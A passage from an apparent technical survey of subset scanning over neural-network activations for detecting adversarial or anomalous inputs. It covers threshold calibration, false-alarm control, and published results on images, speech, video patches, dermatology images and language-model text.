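The loss is much greater for stereotypes. In batches that were half stereotypes, the scan returned 93% of the stereotypes and 13% of the normal sentences. When stereotypes made up a tenth of the batch, it returned 38% of them and 39% of the normal sentences, which is no better than choosing at random. Rateike and colleagues conclude that their method works better the more anomalous data a batch contains. The improvement is less clear for toxic text, because recall was lower at 50% toxic than at 10%. At 90% toxic, precision reached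 0.97, but random choice would have given 0.90, and the scan found only 18% of the toxic texts.

Two papers differ on when to scan inputs individually. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space* recommends individual scans when at most 10% of the batch is generated, while *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* reports a high AUROC for group scans of batches with 10% generated inputs, even where individual scans did little better than guessing. An operator who does not know the proportion of generated inputs can run both kinds of scan, as long as the false-alarm rate accounts for both.

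Rateike and colleagues used the Higher Criticism statistic for batches with few anomalies because it tends to return smaller sets. McFowland and colleagues' tests on network records support this choice. Higher Criticism was generally best at picking out attacks when they made up 1% of the data, while Berk-Jones was among the best at 10%. But on the customs records, Berk-Jones did better in nine of ten tests, including most of those with 1% anomalies, so the proportion of anomalies alone does not determine which statistic works better.

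### How the rest of the batch affects the result

Whether a group scan returns an input can depend on the other inputs in the batch, whereas a classifier that examines inputs one at a time gives an input the same label in any batch. If input 2 in the four-by-four example had the same p-values as input 3, the best set would be inputs 2 and 3 with nodes 1 and 4. The scan would then leave out input 1, although input 1 had not changed. An input that the scan leaves out may therefore still be anomalous.

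A batch may also contain two anomalies that affect different nodes, and one scan may return only the stronger. McFowland and colleagues remove the returned records and scan again, up to 20 times. Each further pass returns some inputs even if no anomalies remain, so both recall and false alarms rise. When a tenth of the batch was toxic text, two more passes of Rateike and colleagues' two-sided scan at layer 24 raised recall from 37% to 58%. By then the scan had flagged 46% of the batch, and its precision was 13%.

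Large batches can also make chance flaws in the background set look like anomalies. With 999 background inputs, the most extreme of 1,000 nodes will typically give about 7% of normal inputs a p-value at or below 0.05. This hardly affects a scan of one input. But in a batch of 10,000 normal inputs, that node has about 700 significant p-values instead of the expected 500, an excess of nine standard deviations. The scan may report this as an anomaly shared by the inputs, even though it comes from the background set.

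## Telling a real pattern from a chance one

Even a normal input contains a high-scoring subset, so an operator has to know how high scores can get by chance before treating one as evidence of an anomaly.

### The score of a normal input

For a normal input whose J nodes have independent p-values, the k lowest p-values have a Berk-Jones score of about k ln(J/k). This score is largest at k = J/e, where its derivative, ln(J/k) − 1, is zero. Since ln(J/k) = 1 at that point, the highest score is also about J/e.

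For the 96,800 nodes that Speakman and colleagues scanned in 2018, J/e is about 35,600. With no limit on the threshold, an ordinary input yields a "most anomalous" set of about 35,600 nodes with a score of about 35,600. A set of that size chosen before looking at the p-values would usually score in the low single digits, so nearly all of the score comes from the search. These figures, like the others for 96,800 nodes below, are calculated from the formula and are not published measurements.

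The score also varies from one normal input to the next. At the best threshold, 1/e, each significant node adds ln(e) = 1 to the score, so the score has the same standard deviation as the number of significant nodes, which is √(J × (1/e) × (1 − 1/e)), or about 150.

The chance score also grows in proportion to the number of nodes when each node has many p-values, as in a scan of a fixed group of inputs. McFowland, Somanchi and Neill proved this for medical and social experiments, where the search selects groups of people instead of nodes. If every group contains many people and the treatment has no effect, the best unrestricted selection scores about 0.202 times the number of groups. A scan of 1,000 nodes over a large fixed set of normal inputs would therefore score about 202. Their formula does not contain α, so lowering α_max does not reduce this score as long as each node still has many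 p-values below α_max. The score is higher if the search also selects the inputs.

### What the limit on the threshold does

A loose α_max made the 15-node attack hard to tell from normal data, and in a wide layer it can hide an attack completely. Suppose an attack moves 100 of the 96,800 nodes to the smallest possible p-value. About 37 of them would have had p-values below 1/e anyway, so the attack adds only 63 significant nodes and raises the score by 63. Chance alone moves the score by about 150, so this increase can't be distinguished from normal variation.

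When α_max is 0.001, a normal input has about 97 significant nodes, with a standard deviation of 9.8. The attack raises that number to 197, an increase of ten standard deviations.

A low limit has the opposite effect on weak, widespread patterns. The last column of the table shows an anomaly that spreads the p-values of 5,000 nodes evenly between 0 and 0.5, which makes each p-value twice as likely as usual to fall below any threshold in that range.

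| α_max | Nodes returned for a normal input | Score of a normal input | Increase from 100 extreme nodes, in standard deviations | Increase from 5,000 slightly unusual nodes, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 35,600 | 0.4 | 12.3 |
| 0.05 | 4,840 | 14,500 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 968 | 4,460 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 97 | 669 | 10.2 | 0.5 |

The scan can miss the 100 extreme nodes even though it tries every threshold up to α_max, because the highest score is almost always at α_max when α_max is below 1/e. If the background set has 9,000 inputs and α_max is 0.05, an attack would have to push about 2,300 nodes to the smallest possible p-value before a threshold at that p-value scored higher than one at 0.05.

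A single-input scan that allows any combination of nodes is therefore close to a count of the nodes with p-values at or below α_max. Evaluations of such a scan should include that count as a baseline, since it needs no search. The search is more useful in a group scan, where it has to find which inputs share which nodes.

The operator can also set a lower limit on α. McFowland, Somanchi and Neill usually keep it near zero, but suggest a larger value for anyone who wants to avoid sets consisting of a few extremely low p-values.

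### Why simulated p-values give the wrong threshold

If the nodes are independent, an operator can set the threshold by scanning many simulated inputs, each made of 96,800 independent uniform p-values, because normal inputs have uniform p-values at every node. This method can fail badly when the nodes are even slightly correlated.

In a layer of 96,800 nodes, an average correlation of only 0.001 between the nodes' significance indicators makes the standard deviation of the number of significant nodes about ten times as large as it would be if the indicators were independent. With α_max at 1, the standard deviation rises from 150 to about 1,480.

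Only 1% of the simulated inputs exceed a threshold of about 35,960. If the real scores follow a bell curve with the larger standard deviation, about 40% of normal inputs exceed that threshold. The same correlation shrinks the effect of the 100-node attack at α_max = 0.001 from ten standard deviations to one. In a real layer, the attack therefore stands out less at a low α_max than the table suggests.

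Shuffling the data is a common way to set a threshold when the distribution of normal data is unknown. Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues (2015), in *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies*, studied this approach for scans that look for an unusual interval in a sequence of independent measurements. Shuffling breaks up any real interval, so the scores of shuffled sequences show what chance can produce. They proved that, for a broad family of distributions and long sequences, the test detects intervals about as well as one calibrated with the true distribution of normal data.

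But Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that shuffling makes sense only if the allowed sets have some structure. In an unrestricted subset scan, moving the p-values to different nodes doesn't change the highest score, because the scan can select the same p-values wherever they are. The eight-node example would still score 10.52 after any shuffle.

In a group scan, shuffling each node's p-values separately across the inputs changes the score, but it also destroys the correlations between nodes. Simulated p-values have the same flaw. The operator needs data with the right correlations, which real normal inputs provide.

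### Setting a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate

To scan single inputs with a chosen false-alarm rate, an operator can use T normal inputs that are in neither the background set nor the network's training data:

1. Scan each of the T held-out inputs with the same background set, layer, score and α_max that the detector will use.
2. Scan the tested input and count the held-out inputs that score at least as high. Call this number T_beat.
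3. Compute (T_beat + 1)/(T + 1).
4. Flag the input if the result is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate.

Comparing an input's scan score with the scores of held-out normal inputs gives an empirical p-value, just as comparing activations does for a single node. If new normal inputs are exchangeable with the held-out ones, the false-alarm rate, averaged over possible held-out sets, is at most the chosen rate. This holds even if the nodes are dependent or their p-values are inaccurate, because these problems affect tested and held-out normal inputs in the same way.

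With 999 held-out inputs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an input raises an alarm if its score exceeds the tenth-highest held-out score. At most nine held-out inputs then score as high, and (9 + 1)/1,000 is 0.01. At this rate, a detector that screens 10,000 normal inputs a day raises about 100 false alarms.

A 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 held-out inputs. With only 99, the threshold is their highest score, which varies a lot from sample to sample, and the detector's true false-alarm rate has a 14% chance of being over 2%. With 999 held-out inputs, this chance is about 0.5%.

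Reusing the background inputs as the held-out set would make the threshold too low. A background input ranked against the background set always ties with itself, so its p-values cannot be smaller than 2/(M + 1). Its score will therefore tend to be lower than a new normal input's, and the detector will raise too many false alarms.

The operator has to repeat the calibration whenever the scan or the normal inputs change. For example, if a replacement camera produces slightly sharper images, every image may score higher than the old held-out ones.

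### The randomisation test for batches

McFowland and colleagues described this kind of test in 2013 for scans of many records at once. They create T replica data sets, each with as many records as the tested one, either by drawing records at random from the training data or by generating them from a model of normal data. They scan every replica and compute the p-value (T_beat + 1)/(T + 1), where T_beat is the number of replicas that score higher than the tested data. Reporting a pattern only when the p-value is below a chosen level keeps the probability of any false report at or below that level.

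For a network, each replica is a batch of normal inputs. Drawing whole inputs preserves the correlations between nodes, which a model of normal activations might get wrong.

McFowland and colleagues count only replicas that score strictly higher than the tested batch, leaving out ties. If α_max is so low that most normal batches score zero, a tested batch that also scores zero could have a T_beat of zero and the smallest possible p-value. Counting ties as well prevents this.

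Drawing the same input twice within a replica is also a mistake, because the two copies have identical p-values and look like inputs that share a pattern. This raises the replica's score and makes the test less sensitive. Drawing without repeats solves the problem, but separate batches require many inputs. A pool of 5,000 inputs provides 50 batches of 100, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Overlapping batches provide more replicas, but their scores are no longer independent, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

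The main drawback is computing time, which grows with the number of replicas. A published scan of 100 images took 94 seconds, so 999 replicas at that speed would take about 26 hours. The operator can reuse the replicas' scores for every later batch of the same size.

If the first set is significant, the operator may want to look for a second pattern. Wang and colleagues describe doing this in a graph by either deleting the nodes in the first set or changing their p-values to 1. The operator then runs the search again and compares the new score with the same threshold. This test is conservative for the second pattern because the threshold comes from the highest-scoring sets in complete data.

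### Combining several scans

An operator who does not know whether to expect a few extreme nodes or many slightly unusual ones can run scans with several values of α_max, and can also scan several layers. But ten scans that each flag 1% of normal inputs can together flag up to 10%.

When scans cover different layers or values of α_max, dividing the total false-alarm rate between them is safer than keeping the highest raw score. A normal input's score grows with both the number of nodes and α_max, so the highest score would nearly always come from the largest layer or the largest α_max. For ten scans and a total rate of 1%, each scan gets 0.1%, which requires at least 999 held-out inputs.

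A two-stage ranking leaves less of the allowed false-alarm rate unused when the scans give similar results. Wang and colleagues describe it for graph nodes that each have several measurements, following a 2014 paper by Chen and Neill. When the method is applied to scans, the first stage ranks every input, tested or held out, against all the others in each scan. This gives each input one p-value per scan, and only the smallest is kept. The second stage ranks the tested input's smallest p-value against those of the held-out inputs, which accounts for the number of scans and any correlation between them.

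Research on interval scans shows that using a single threshold for all intervals makes long anomalies hard to detect. A sequence of 1,000 measurements contains 1,000 intervals of length 1 but only ten separate ones of length 100, so short intervals produce the highest chance scores. Walther and Perry (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic*, examined a well-known correction that lowers the threshold for long intervals. For 1,000 measurements, the correction also raises the threshold for a single measurement from 4.14 to 5.09 standard deviations.

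Walther and Perry avoid most of this loss by giving up some sensitivity to the longest intervals. One of their methods groups intervals of similar length and gives each group its own share of the false-alarm rate. A network operator could do the same with ranges of α, giving the largest share to the range that best detects the anomalies that matter most. Walther and Perry's results are for independent measurements, so the thresholds would still have to come from held-out inputs.

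### Correcting the score itself

A threshold chosen using held-out inputs controls the false-alarm rate but does not change which set the scan returns. For graph scans that must return a connected set of nodes, Wang and colleagues tried to correct the returned set as well.

They first measured how high scores get by chance. They simulated uniform p-values, with no anomaly present, on random graphs of 1,000 nodes and on two real networks, one of 7,066 Wikipedia users linked by votes and one of 21,363 physicists linked by joint papers. For each set size and thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09, they estimated the largest share of significant nodes in any connected set of that size. The highest scores ranged from 132 on the sparser random graphs to 2,677 on the network of physicists.

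Wang and colleagues identify three ways these chance sets harm the scan. The scan misses weak patterns, because a real pattern has to outscore the chance sets. It favours loose thresholds even when the real pattern consists of very small p-values. It also returns sets that are too large, because the highest-scoring chance set included nearly every significant node on all four types of graph.

Their correction replaces α in the score with the share that chance would produce after a search. For sets of N nodes, this share is

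α′(N, α) = the expected value, for normal data, of the largest N_α(S)/N among all allowed sets S of size N

The corrected Berk-Jones score is N times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed share of significant nodes and α′(N, α). A set scores highly only if it has more significant nodes than the best set of the same size in normal data usually has. Wang and colleagues estimate α′ from 200 simulated data sets. They use the same approximate search on the simulated and tested data so that its errors affect both.

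One example on the Wikipedia graph used a planted anomaly of 100 nodes, 75% of them significant at 0.01. This set has an ordinary Berk-Jones score of 289. But at a threshold of 0.09, a set of 900 nodes has 74.4% significant nodes and scores about 1,100, so the ordinary scan returns the larger set, even though only 8% of its nodes are anomalous. Even normal data would produce a set of 900 nodes with 69.9% significant, so the larger set's corrected score is only 4.5.

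The corrected scan instead returns 202 nodes at a threshold of 0.01, with a score of 62. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.69 for this set. These figures are inconsistent with its size, because finding 69 of the 100 anomalous nodes in a set of 202 gives a precision of 0.34. Even that is about four times the precision of the ordinary scan.

Their larger experiments plant anomalies of five strengths and measure the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The published averages are 0.603 for the corrected scan and 0.451 for GraphScan, the best of the earlier methods. GraphScan was too slow for the larger graphs, so its average covers only the two smallest. On those two, the detailed results give the following averages:

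| Method | Average F-score on the two smallest graphs |
|---|---|
| Corrected scan | 0.63 |
| GraphScan | 0.45 |
| Same search as the corrected scan, ordinary score | 0.14 |

The last row shows that the improvement comes from the correction, not the search method. On the Wikipedia graph, the correction raised precision for the strongest anomalies from 0.11 to 0.97, while recall fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. For the weakest anomalies, precision rose from 0.07 to 0.23, but recall fell from 0.63 to 0.40.

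The correction improved detection much less. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the search with the ordinary score detected 94% of the weakest anomalies on the Wikipedia graph and 96% on the network of physicists, compared with 100% for the corrected version. The correction is therefore more useful for identifying which nodes are anomalous than for detecting that an anomaly is present.

Wang and colleagues tested the correction only on graphs. A year later, Rateike and colleagues scanned language-model activations with ordinary scores. The graph results may not carry over to activations, since the simulated p-values were independent.

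The correction also has a problem when it is applied to a single input and any nodes can combine. In the 100-node attack, the best set at α = 0.001 has 197 nodes, all of them significant. A normal input has about 97 significant nodes at this threshold, so the expected largest share of significant nodes in a set of 197 is 0.49, and the attack's corrected score is 197 ln(1/0.49), or about 140. But at α = 1/e, a normal input with one standard deviation more significant nodes than average gets a corrected score of about 160, which is higher than the attack's. The correction removes most of the bias towards loose thresholds but not all of it, so the operator still needs a low α_max.

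On the other hand, α′ would take much less computation to estimate for this kind of scan. The largest possible number of significant nodes in a set of N is N or the total number of significant nodes, whichever is smaller, so the operator only has to count the significant nodes in held-out inputs. By comparison, the 200 simulations on the Wikipedia graph took about 89 hours of processor time. Wang and colleagues also derived lower bounds for α′ that took 59 seconds to compute, with some loss of accuracy for weak anomalies.

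### Narrowing the search

Scanning only part of the network lowers the score expected by chance. If the 100 extreme nodes all lie in one layer of 10,000, and only that layer is scanned at α_max = 0.001, an average of ten nodes would be significant by chance, with a standard deviation of 3.2 if nodes are independent. The attack then adds about 32 standard deviations instead of ten. But the scan will miss anomalies in other layers.

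Searching small neighbourhoods has a similar effect. Ten extra nodes with p-values at or below 0.001 add only one standard deviation to a count over all 96,800 nodes. If all ten lie in one neighbourhood of 1,000 nodes, the count there rises from about one to 11. A count that high would occur about once in 100 million times if the nodes were independent. But neighbouring nodes are often the most strongly correlated in a layer, so such clusters are more common in normal inputs than this figure implies. The threshold has to be set using the highest neighbourhood score from each held-out input.

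McFowland and colleagues restrict which inputs can be grouped together. They define a distance between inputs, take each input's neighbourhood within a chosen radius, and search each neighbourhood separately. This fits their assumption that a single process generates similar anomalies. In a network scan, the restriction would prevent an unusual photograph of a dog from being grouped with an unusual photograph of a car just because they share a few nodes by chance. But the restricted search would also miss an attack that alters very different images in the same way.

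Requiring the nodes to be connected rules out more sets, but it may help less than expected. On the sparser random graphs of 1,000 nodes, an unrestricted search with a threshold of 0.09 would find about 90 significant nodes and score 217, while Wang and colleagues' connected sets scored 132. On the network of physicists, the corresponding scores are about 4,630 and 2,677. The requirement removed only about 40% of the chance score in both cases, and it makes an exact search impractical on large graphs.

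Alternatively, the operator can give nodes prior weights, so that the scan needs stronger evidence to include some nodes than others. For fixed α and β (the assumed probability that an anomalous node is significant), each significant node adds ln(β/α) to the Berk-Jones log-likelihood ratio, and each other node adds ln((1 − β)/(1 − α)), which is negative. The operator adds each node's prior log-odds of being anomalous to its term. The best set is then every node whose total is positive, and the scan repeats this for different values of α and β.

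Suppose an operator expects about 100 of the 96,800 nodes to be anomalous. The prior log-odds for each node are ln(100/96,700), or −6.9. Significance at 0.001 adds at most ln(1,000), or 6.9, so the total for a significant node is at most about zero, which means even odds of being anomalous. This agrees with the earlier count of 100 anomalous nodes and 97 chance ones.

Giving nodes different weights can direct the search to the parts of a network where the operator expects anomalies, but it can also hide an anomaly elsewhere. If the operator derives the weights from known attacks, the scan relies on labelled examples, and a fair test has to use other attacks.

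### What the returned set says about individual nodes

A low p-value for the whole input means that normal inputs rarely score so high, but the returned nodes are not necessarily all anomalous. In the 100-node attack with α_max at 0.001, about half of the returned nodes are there by chance. With α_max at 1, the widespread anomaly of 5,000 nodes stands out by 12 standard deviations, but it affected only about 3,700 of the 37,400 returned nodes.

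The held-out inputs give a rough estimate of how many returned nodes are real. If an input has 197 significant nodes and normal inputs average 97, the excess is 100, or about half the set. This estimate is reliable only if the count varies little between normal inputs. With a correlation of 0.001 between nodes, the count's standard deviation is also about 97, so the entire excess could be due to chance. The estimate also does not identify which nodes belong to the excess.

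A second altered input can help to separate real nodes from chance ones. If each node had an independent 0.001 chance of being returned for each input, only about 0.1 of the 96,800 nodes would be expected to appear in both returned sets. But two photographs of similar scenes also share activations for reasons unrelated to the alteration, so the investigator should compare the overlap with that between pairs of normal photographs of the same kind.

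McFowland, Somanchi and Neill give conditions under which a scan finds exactly the affected groups. The effect must be strong enough and sufficiently uniform across those groups, and their theory assumes many p-values in every group. A single input doesn't meet this last condition because it has only one p-value per node. A group scan comes closer, but it may still leave out weakly affected nodes when an attack affects others strongly. A node missing from the returned set may therefore still be affected.

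A node that reliably responds to an attack may be reacting to the altered pixels without contributing to the wrong label. To test whether it contributes, an investigator could run the altered input again with the node's activation set to a normal value and see whether the label changes.

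## How well it detects altered images and audio

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers tested subset scanning on altered photographs, handwritten digits, speech recordings and video frames. The best AUROCs were close to 1, but AUROC depended heavily on which layer they scanned, and in some layers altered inputs scored lower than clean ones.

### The first test, on small photographs

Speakman and colleagues ran their 2018 test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They used a simple convolutional network with 96,800 tanh nodes and a background set of 9,000 images. They compared the scores of 1,000 other clean images with those of their altered versions.

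The simplest attack tested was the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, it calculates whether a higher or lower value would increase the network's error, then changes the value by a fixed amount, ε, in that direction. The Basic Iterative Method repeats this in many small steps. Carlini-Wagner attacks instead search for a very small change that produces a wrong label.

| Attack | AUROC, all nodes scored as one set | AUROC, highest-scoring set |
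|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.05 | 0.825 | 0.942 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0.696 | 0.876 |

For Carlini-Wagner attacks, the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60, little better than guessing. Smaller changes to the image probably leave smaller traces in the activations.

The gains in the table are large, but they may have little to do with leaving out ordinary nodes. When each node has a single p-value and the threshold is fixed, the best subset's score and the whole network's score both rise with the number of significant nodes, so they rank images almost identically. The exceptions are images with fewer significant nodes than expected, which all score zero when the whole network is treated as one set. The two scores differ mainly because they peak at different thresholds. A plain count of significant nodes might have worked as well as the subset search.

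Detection improved further when Speakman and colleagues scanned only the first pooling layer, which condenses neighbouring outputs of the layer before it. A narrower search produces lower scores by chance, and the alteration was evidently easy to detect in that layer.

### An autoencoder and four attacks

In 2020, Cintas and colleagues scanned three small autoencoders, one each for the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They trained a separate classifier on each collection and aimed the attacks at the classifier, using the autoencoder only as a detector.

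The comparison by layer used 7,000 background images, 1,500 clean images and 1,500 altered ones. It covered four attacks. The fast gradient sign method and the Basic Iterative Method both had ε set to 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The third attack, DeepFool, estimates the smallest change that would move an image across the boundary between two classes. The fourth, HopSkipJump, finds a similar change using only the classifier's predictions.

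The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four attacks for each convolutional layer. The first three layers compress the image, and the other four rebuild it.

| Convolutional layer | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.859 to 0.974 | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.515 to 0.686 | 0.941 to 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.478 to 0.507 | 0.382 to 0.617 |
| 4 | 0.247 to 0.483 | 0.261 to 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.282 to 0.474 | 0.161 to 0.228 |
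| 6 | 0.331 to 0.483 | 0.255 to 0.285 |
| 7 | 0.506 to 0.691 | 0.688 to 0.882 |

An AUROC of 0.161 means that an altered image scored higher than a clean one in 16% of pairs. The scan counted unusually large activations, and in the deeper layers altered images had fewer of these than clean images. Treating low scores as suspicious would raise the AUROC to 0.839, but an operator would need labelled examples of attacks to know which layers' scores to reverse.

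Cintas and colleagues also used labelled attacks to identify the first layer as the best, although they describe the method as unsupervised. However, the first convolutional layer and the pooling layer after it did well against all four attacks on both collections, so a layer chosen using one attack would also have worked well against the others.

The near-perfect results on MNIST may be partly due to the images themselves. The digits are white on a black background, so a node that responds to a corner of the image gives the same output for almost every normal image. An attack that brightens the corner even slightly can push that output above all 7,000 background activations and give the node the smallest possible p-value. This would explain why DeepFool, which makes very small changes, was as easy to detect on MNIST as the cruder attacks. A simple check for faint grey in the corners might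 have worked equally well, but the study does not include one.

CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, and there the scan needed much larger alterations. Cintas and colleagues compared it with Defense-GAN, a detector that uses an image generator to reconstruct each image and measures how far the reconstruction differs from the original. They also scanned the autoencoder's own reconstruction errors, pixel by pixel. All the figures below are AUROCs for the fast gradient sign attack:

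| Images | ε | Defense-GAN | Scan of reconstruction errors | Scan of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.234 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 0.353 | 0.672 | 0.974 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.600 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.503 | 0.935 | 0.997 |

The activation scan did at least as well as Defense-GAN in every case. But Defense-GAN did worse than guessing on most of the CIFAR-10 tests, so beating it there means little. At an ε of 0.30, each pixel changes by nearly a third of the brightness range, which a person could easily see.

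Scanning an autoencoder's reconstruction errors also detected altered images better than the usual method of averaging those errors over the image. For the Basic Iterative Method, scanning raised the AUROC from 0.751 to 0.998 on MNIST, but only from 0.641 to 0.698 on Fashion-MNIST. Cintas and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's poorer reconstructions of clothing give clean images more high-scoring pixels by chance.

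When the Fashion-MNIST autoencoder's training data included images altered by the Basic Iterative Method, detection in the first pooling layer got worse. The AUROC fell from 0.972 with clean training data to 0.928 with 1% altered images and 0.850 with 9%. The background images came from the validation set, so the experiment tested the effect of contaminating the training data but not the background.

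All these figures are harder to interpret because the altered group included only images that the attack caused the network to misclassify, while the clean group had no such filter. Images that an attack can easily get misclassified may have been ambiguous beforehand, and a detector could respond to that ambiguity instead of the alteration. Comparing each altered image with its own original would remove the problem.

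### Speech recordings

*Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* tested the method on two speech recognition systems, DeepSpeech and Lingvo. Each attack altered a recording so that the system would transcribe it as a sentence the attacker chose. The study attacked DeepSpeech with a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to sound, and Lingvo with an attack that hides the added noise beneath louder sounds at nearby frequencies, so that listeners are less likely to hear it.

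The DeepSpeech tests used 800 background recordings, 200 clean ones and 90 altered ones from each of two collections. Common Voice consists of volunteers' voice recordings, and LibriSpeech comes from audiobooks. The Lingvo test used 300 background, 100 clean and 100 altered LibriSpeech recordings. The study reports an AUROC for four layers of each system:

| Layer, in the order listed | DeepSpeech, Common Voice | DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | Lingvo, LibriSpeech |
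|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.283 | 0.568 | 0.755 |
| Second | 0.158 | 0.038 | 0.491 |
| Third | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.571 |
| Fourth | 0.903 | 0.527 | 0.479 |

The third DeepSpeech layer gave the study's highest AUROC, 0.982, and the second gave the lowest, 0.038, on the same recordings. Early layers worked best in the autoencoder, but the first two DeepSpeech layers were the worst for Common Voice. The fourth layer worked well on Common Voice but not on LibriSpeech, although the network and the attack were the same.

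The study compares these results with those of Temporal Dependency, a method that checks whether the transcription of part of a recording agrees with the transcription of the whole. Temporal Dependency had AUROCs of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. The scan scores about 0.04 to 0.05 higher if the operator already knows to use the third layer. With any other layer, it does worse than Temporal Dependency.

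The choice of recordings also raises doubts about these results. On Common Voice, the background and clean recordings came from the training set, while the altered ones came from the test set. Differences between the two sets, such as in speakers or microphones, could separate the clean and altered groups even without an attack. On LibriSpeech, the altered recordings were drawn from the first 200 in the test set and the clean ones were numbers 801 to 1,000, so the speakers may again have differed. Scanning the unaltered originals of the attacked recordings would have shown how much of the separation came from the attack.

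### Patches in video frames

The attacks described so far spread small changes over the whole input. In *Spatially Constrained Adversarial Attack Detection and Localization in the Representation Space* (2023), Kim, Cintas and colleagues tested attacks confined to a small area. The networks they tested estimate optical flow, the movement of each pixel from one video frame to the next, which is useful for self-driving cars and robots. The attacker pastes a specially designed square patch at the same place in both frames, as if something had stuck to the camera lens.

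The ordinary scan, which could combine any nodes, performed close to chance. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the search in three ways. First, it treated all the nodes at one image position as a unit. Second, it searched over which of the layer's filters to include, alternating between positions and filters as a group scan alternates between inputs and nodes. Third, all the selected positions had to lie within one square window, which the program moved across the image.

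The table gives AUROCs for the larger patches, which covered 4.8% of the image. KITTI contains road scenes, and MPI-Sintel comes from an animated film.

| Network | KITTI, ordinary scan | KITTI, restricted scan | MPI-Sintel, ordinary scan | MPI-Sintel, restricted scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| FlowNet2 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| PWCNet | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
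| RAFT | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement on KITTI came from the first change, treating each position as a unit, which alone raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.89 for FlowNetC and from 0.52 to 0.90 for RAFT. A patch that affects a twentieth of the image barely changes the total number of significant nodes, which is mostly what an unrestricted scan measures. When the scan has to accept or reject whole positions, a position where many filters respond at once stands out from significant nodes scattered by chance.

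For patches covering 0.5% of the image, the restricted scan's AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.78, and four of the eight were lower than the ordinary scan's. Each AUROC comes from only 50 clean and 50 attacked pairs of frames. With samples that small, random scores would produce AUROCs that vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so most of the small-patch results are consistent with chance.

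Because the location of each patch is known, the patches can also be used to check the set of positions that the scan returns. For RAFT and the larger patches, precision (the share of returned positions that lay inside the patch) averaged about 95%, and the scan found 66% to 70% of the patch. For the smaller patches, precision fell to 1% on KITTI and 18% on MPI-Sintel. Kim and colleagues set the window to a third of the layer's height to match the largest patches, so the larger-patch results depend on some knowledge of the attack.

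### Unfamiliar skin images

An input can be abnormal even if no one has altered it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2022) used a network that classifies skin diseases from images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. They tested whether a scan could detect images from ordinary cameras and phones, and images of two diseases the network had not seen in training.

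They compared the scan with the softmax score, which is the probability the network assigns to its top label and tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. In some tests they also made a small calculated change to every image before the scan, to make familiar and unfamiliar images easier to tell apart.

| Detector | AUROC, camera and phone images | AUROC, first unseen disease | AUROC, second unseen disease |
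|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.744 | 0.809 | 0.732 |
| Scan of the softmax layer | 0.682 | 0.808 | 0.708 |
| Scan of the first convolutional layer | 0.416 | 0.509 | 0.625 |
| Scans of all eight layers summed, with the added change | 0.910 | 0.476 | 0.404 |

The most elaborate version was by far the best at detecting camera and phone images, but it did worse than chance on the unseen diseases. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added change blurs the features that distinguish one disease from another. On the unseen diseases, the softmax score did at least as well as any scan, and it needs no background set and almost no computation.

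They also chose the strength of that change by measuring how well the softmax score detected the unfamiliar images, so the method depended partly on labelled examples. Results varied much more from layer to layer for dark skin than for lighter skin. Kim and colleagues think this may be partly due to the lack of dark skin in the training data. Only about 3.9% of the unseen-disease images and 13% of the camera and phone images showed dark skin. A detector that rejects good photographs because dark skin is rare in its background data would deny some patients a diagnosis.

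### Altered images in groups

Speakman et al. found that group scans work better when more of the batch is altered. The test used CIFAR-10 images and a 20-layer ResNet, a type of network in which some connections skip layers. They altered the images with a targeted form of the Basic Iterative Method, which changes an image to make the network give it a label the attacker has chosen.

A group scan should work well on targeted attacks. If the attacker chooses the same label for many images, nodes that respond to that label are likely to be active in all of them, which gives the scan a shared pattern to find. That pattern might be weaker if the attacker chose a different label for each image. The test therefore supports group scanning for repeated attacks of the same kind, but it does not show how well the method would work on a batch of unrelated attacks.

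### The interference hypothesis

Several layers had an AUROC far below 0.5. Cintas and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder maps an altered image onto the patterns it learned from normal ones. This could explain why an alteration becomes undetectable in a deep layer, but it would only lower the AUROC to 0.5.

Speakman and colleagues had offered a possible explanation in 2018, which they called interference. They proposed that anomalous activations in shallow layers suppress the activations that the original image would have produced deeper in the network. As evidence, they reported that the scan returned a larger share of nodes as anomalous for altered images than for clean ones in shallow layers, but a smaller share in deep layers.

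That pattern could also come from how the scan picks its threshold. Suppose a scan covers all the layers together with no limit on the threshold α. For a normal image, the best threshold is about 0.37, so the scan returns about 37% of the nodes in every layer. If an attack gives a tenth of all nodes, all in shallow layers, p-values just under 0.05, the best threshold drops to about 0.22. The scan then returns only about 22% of the nodes in a deep layer whose activations haven't changed.

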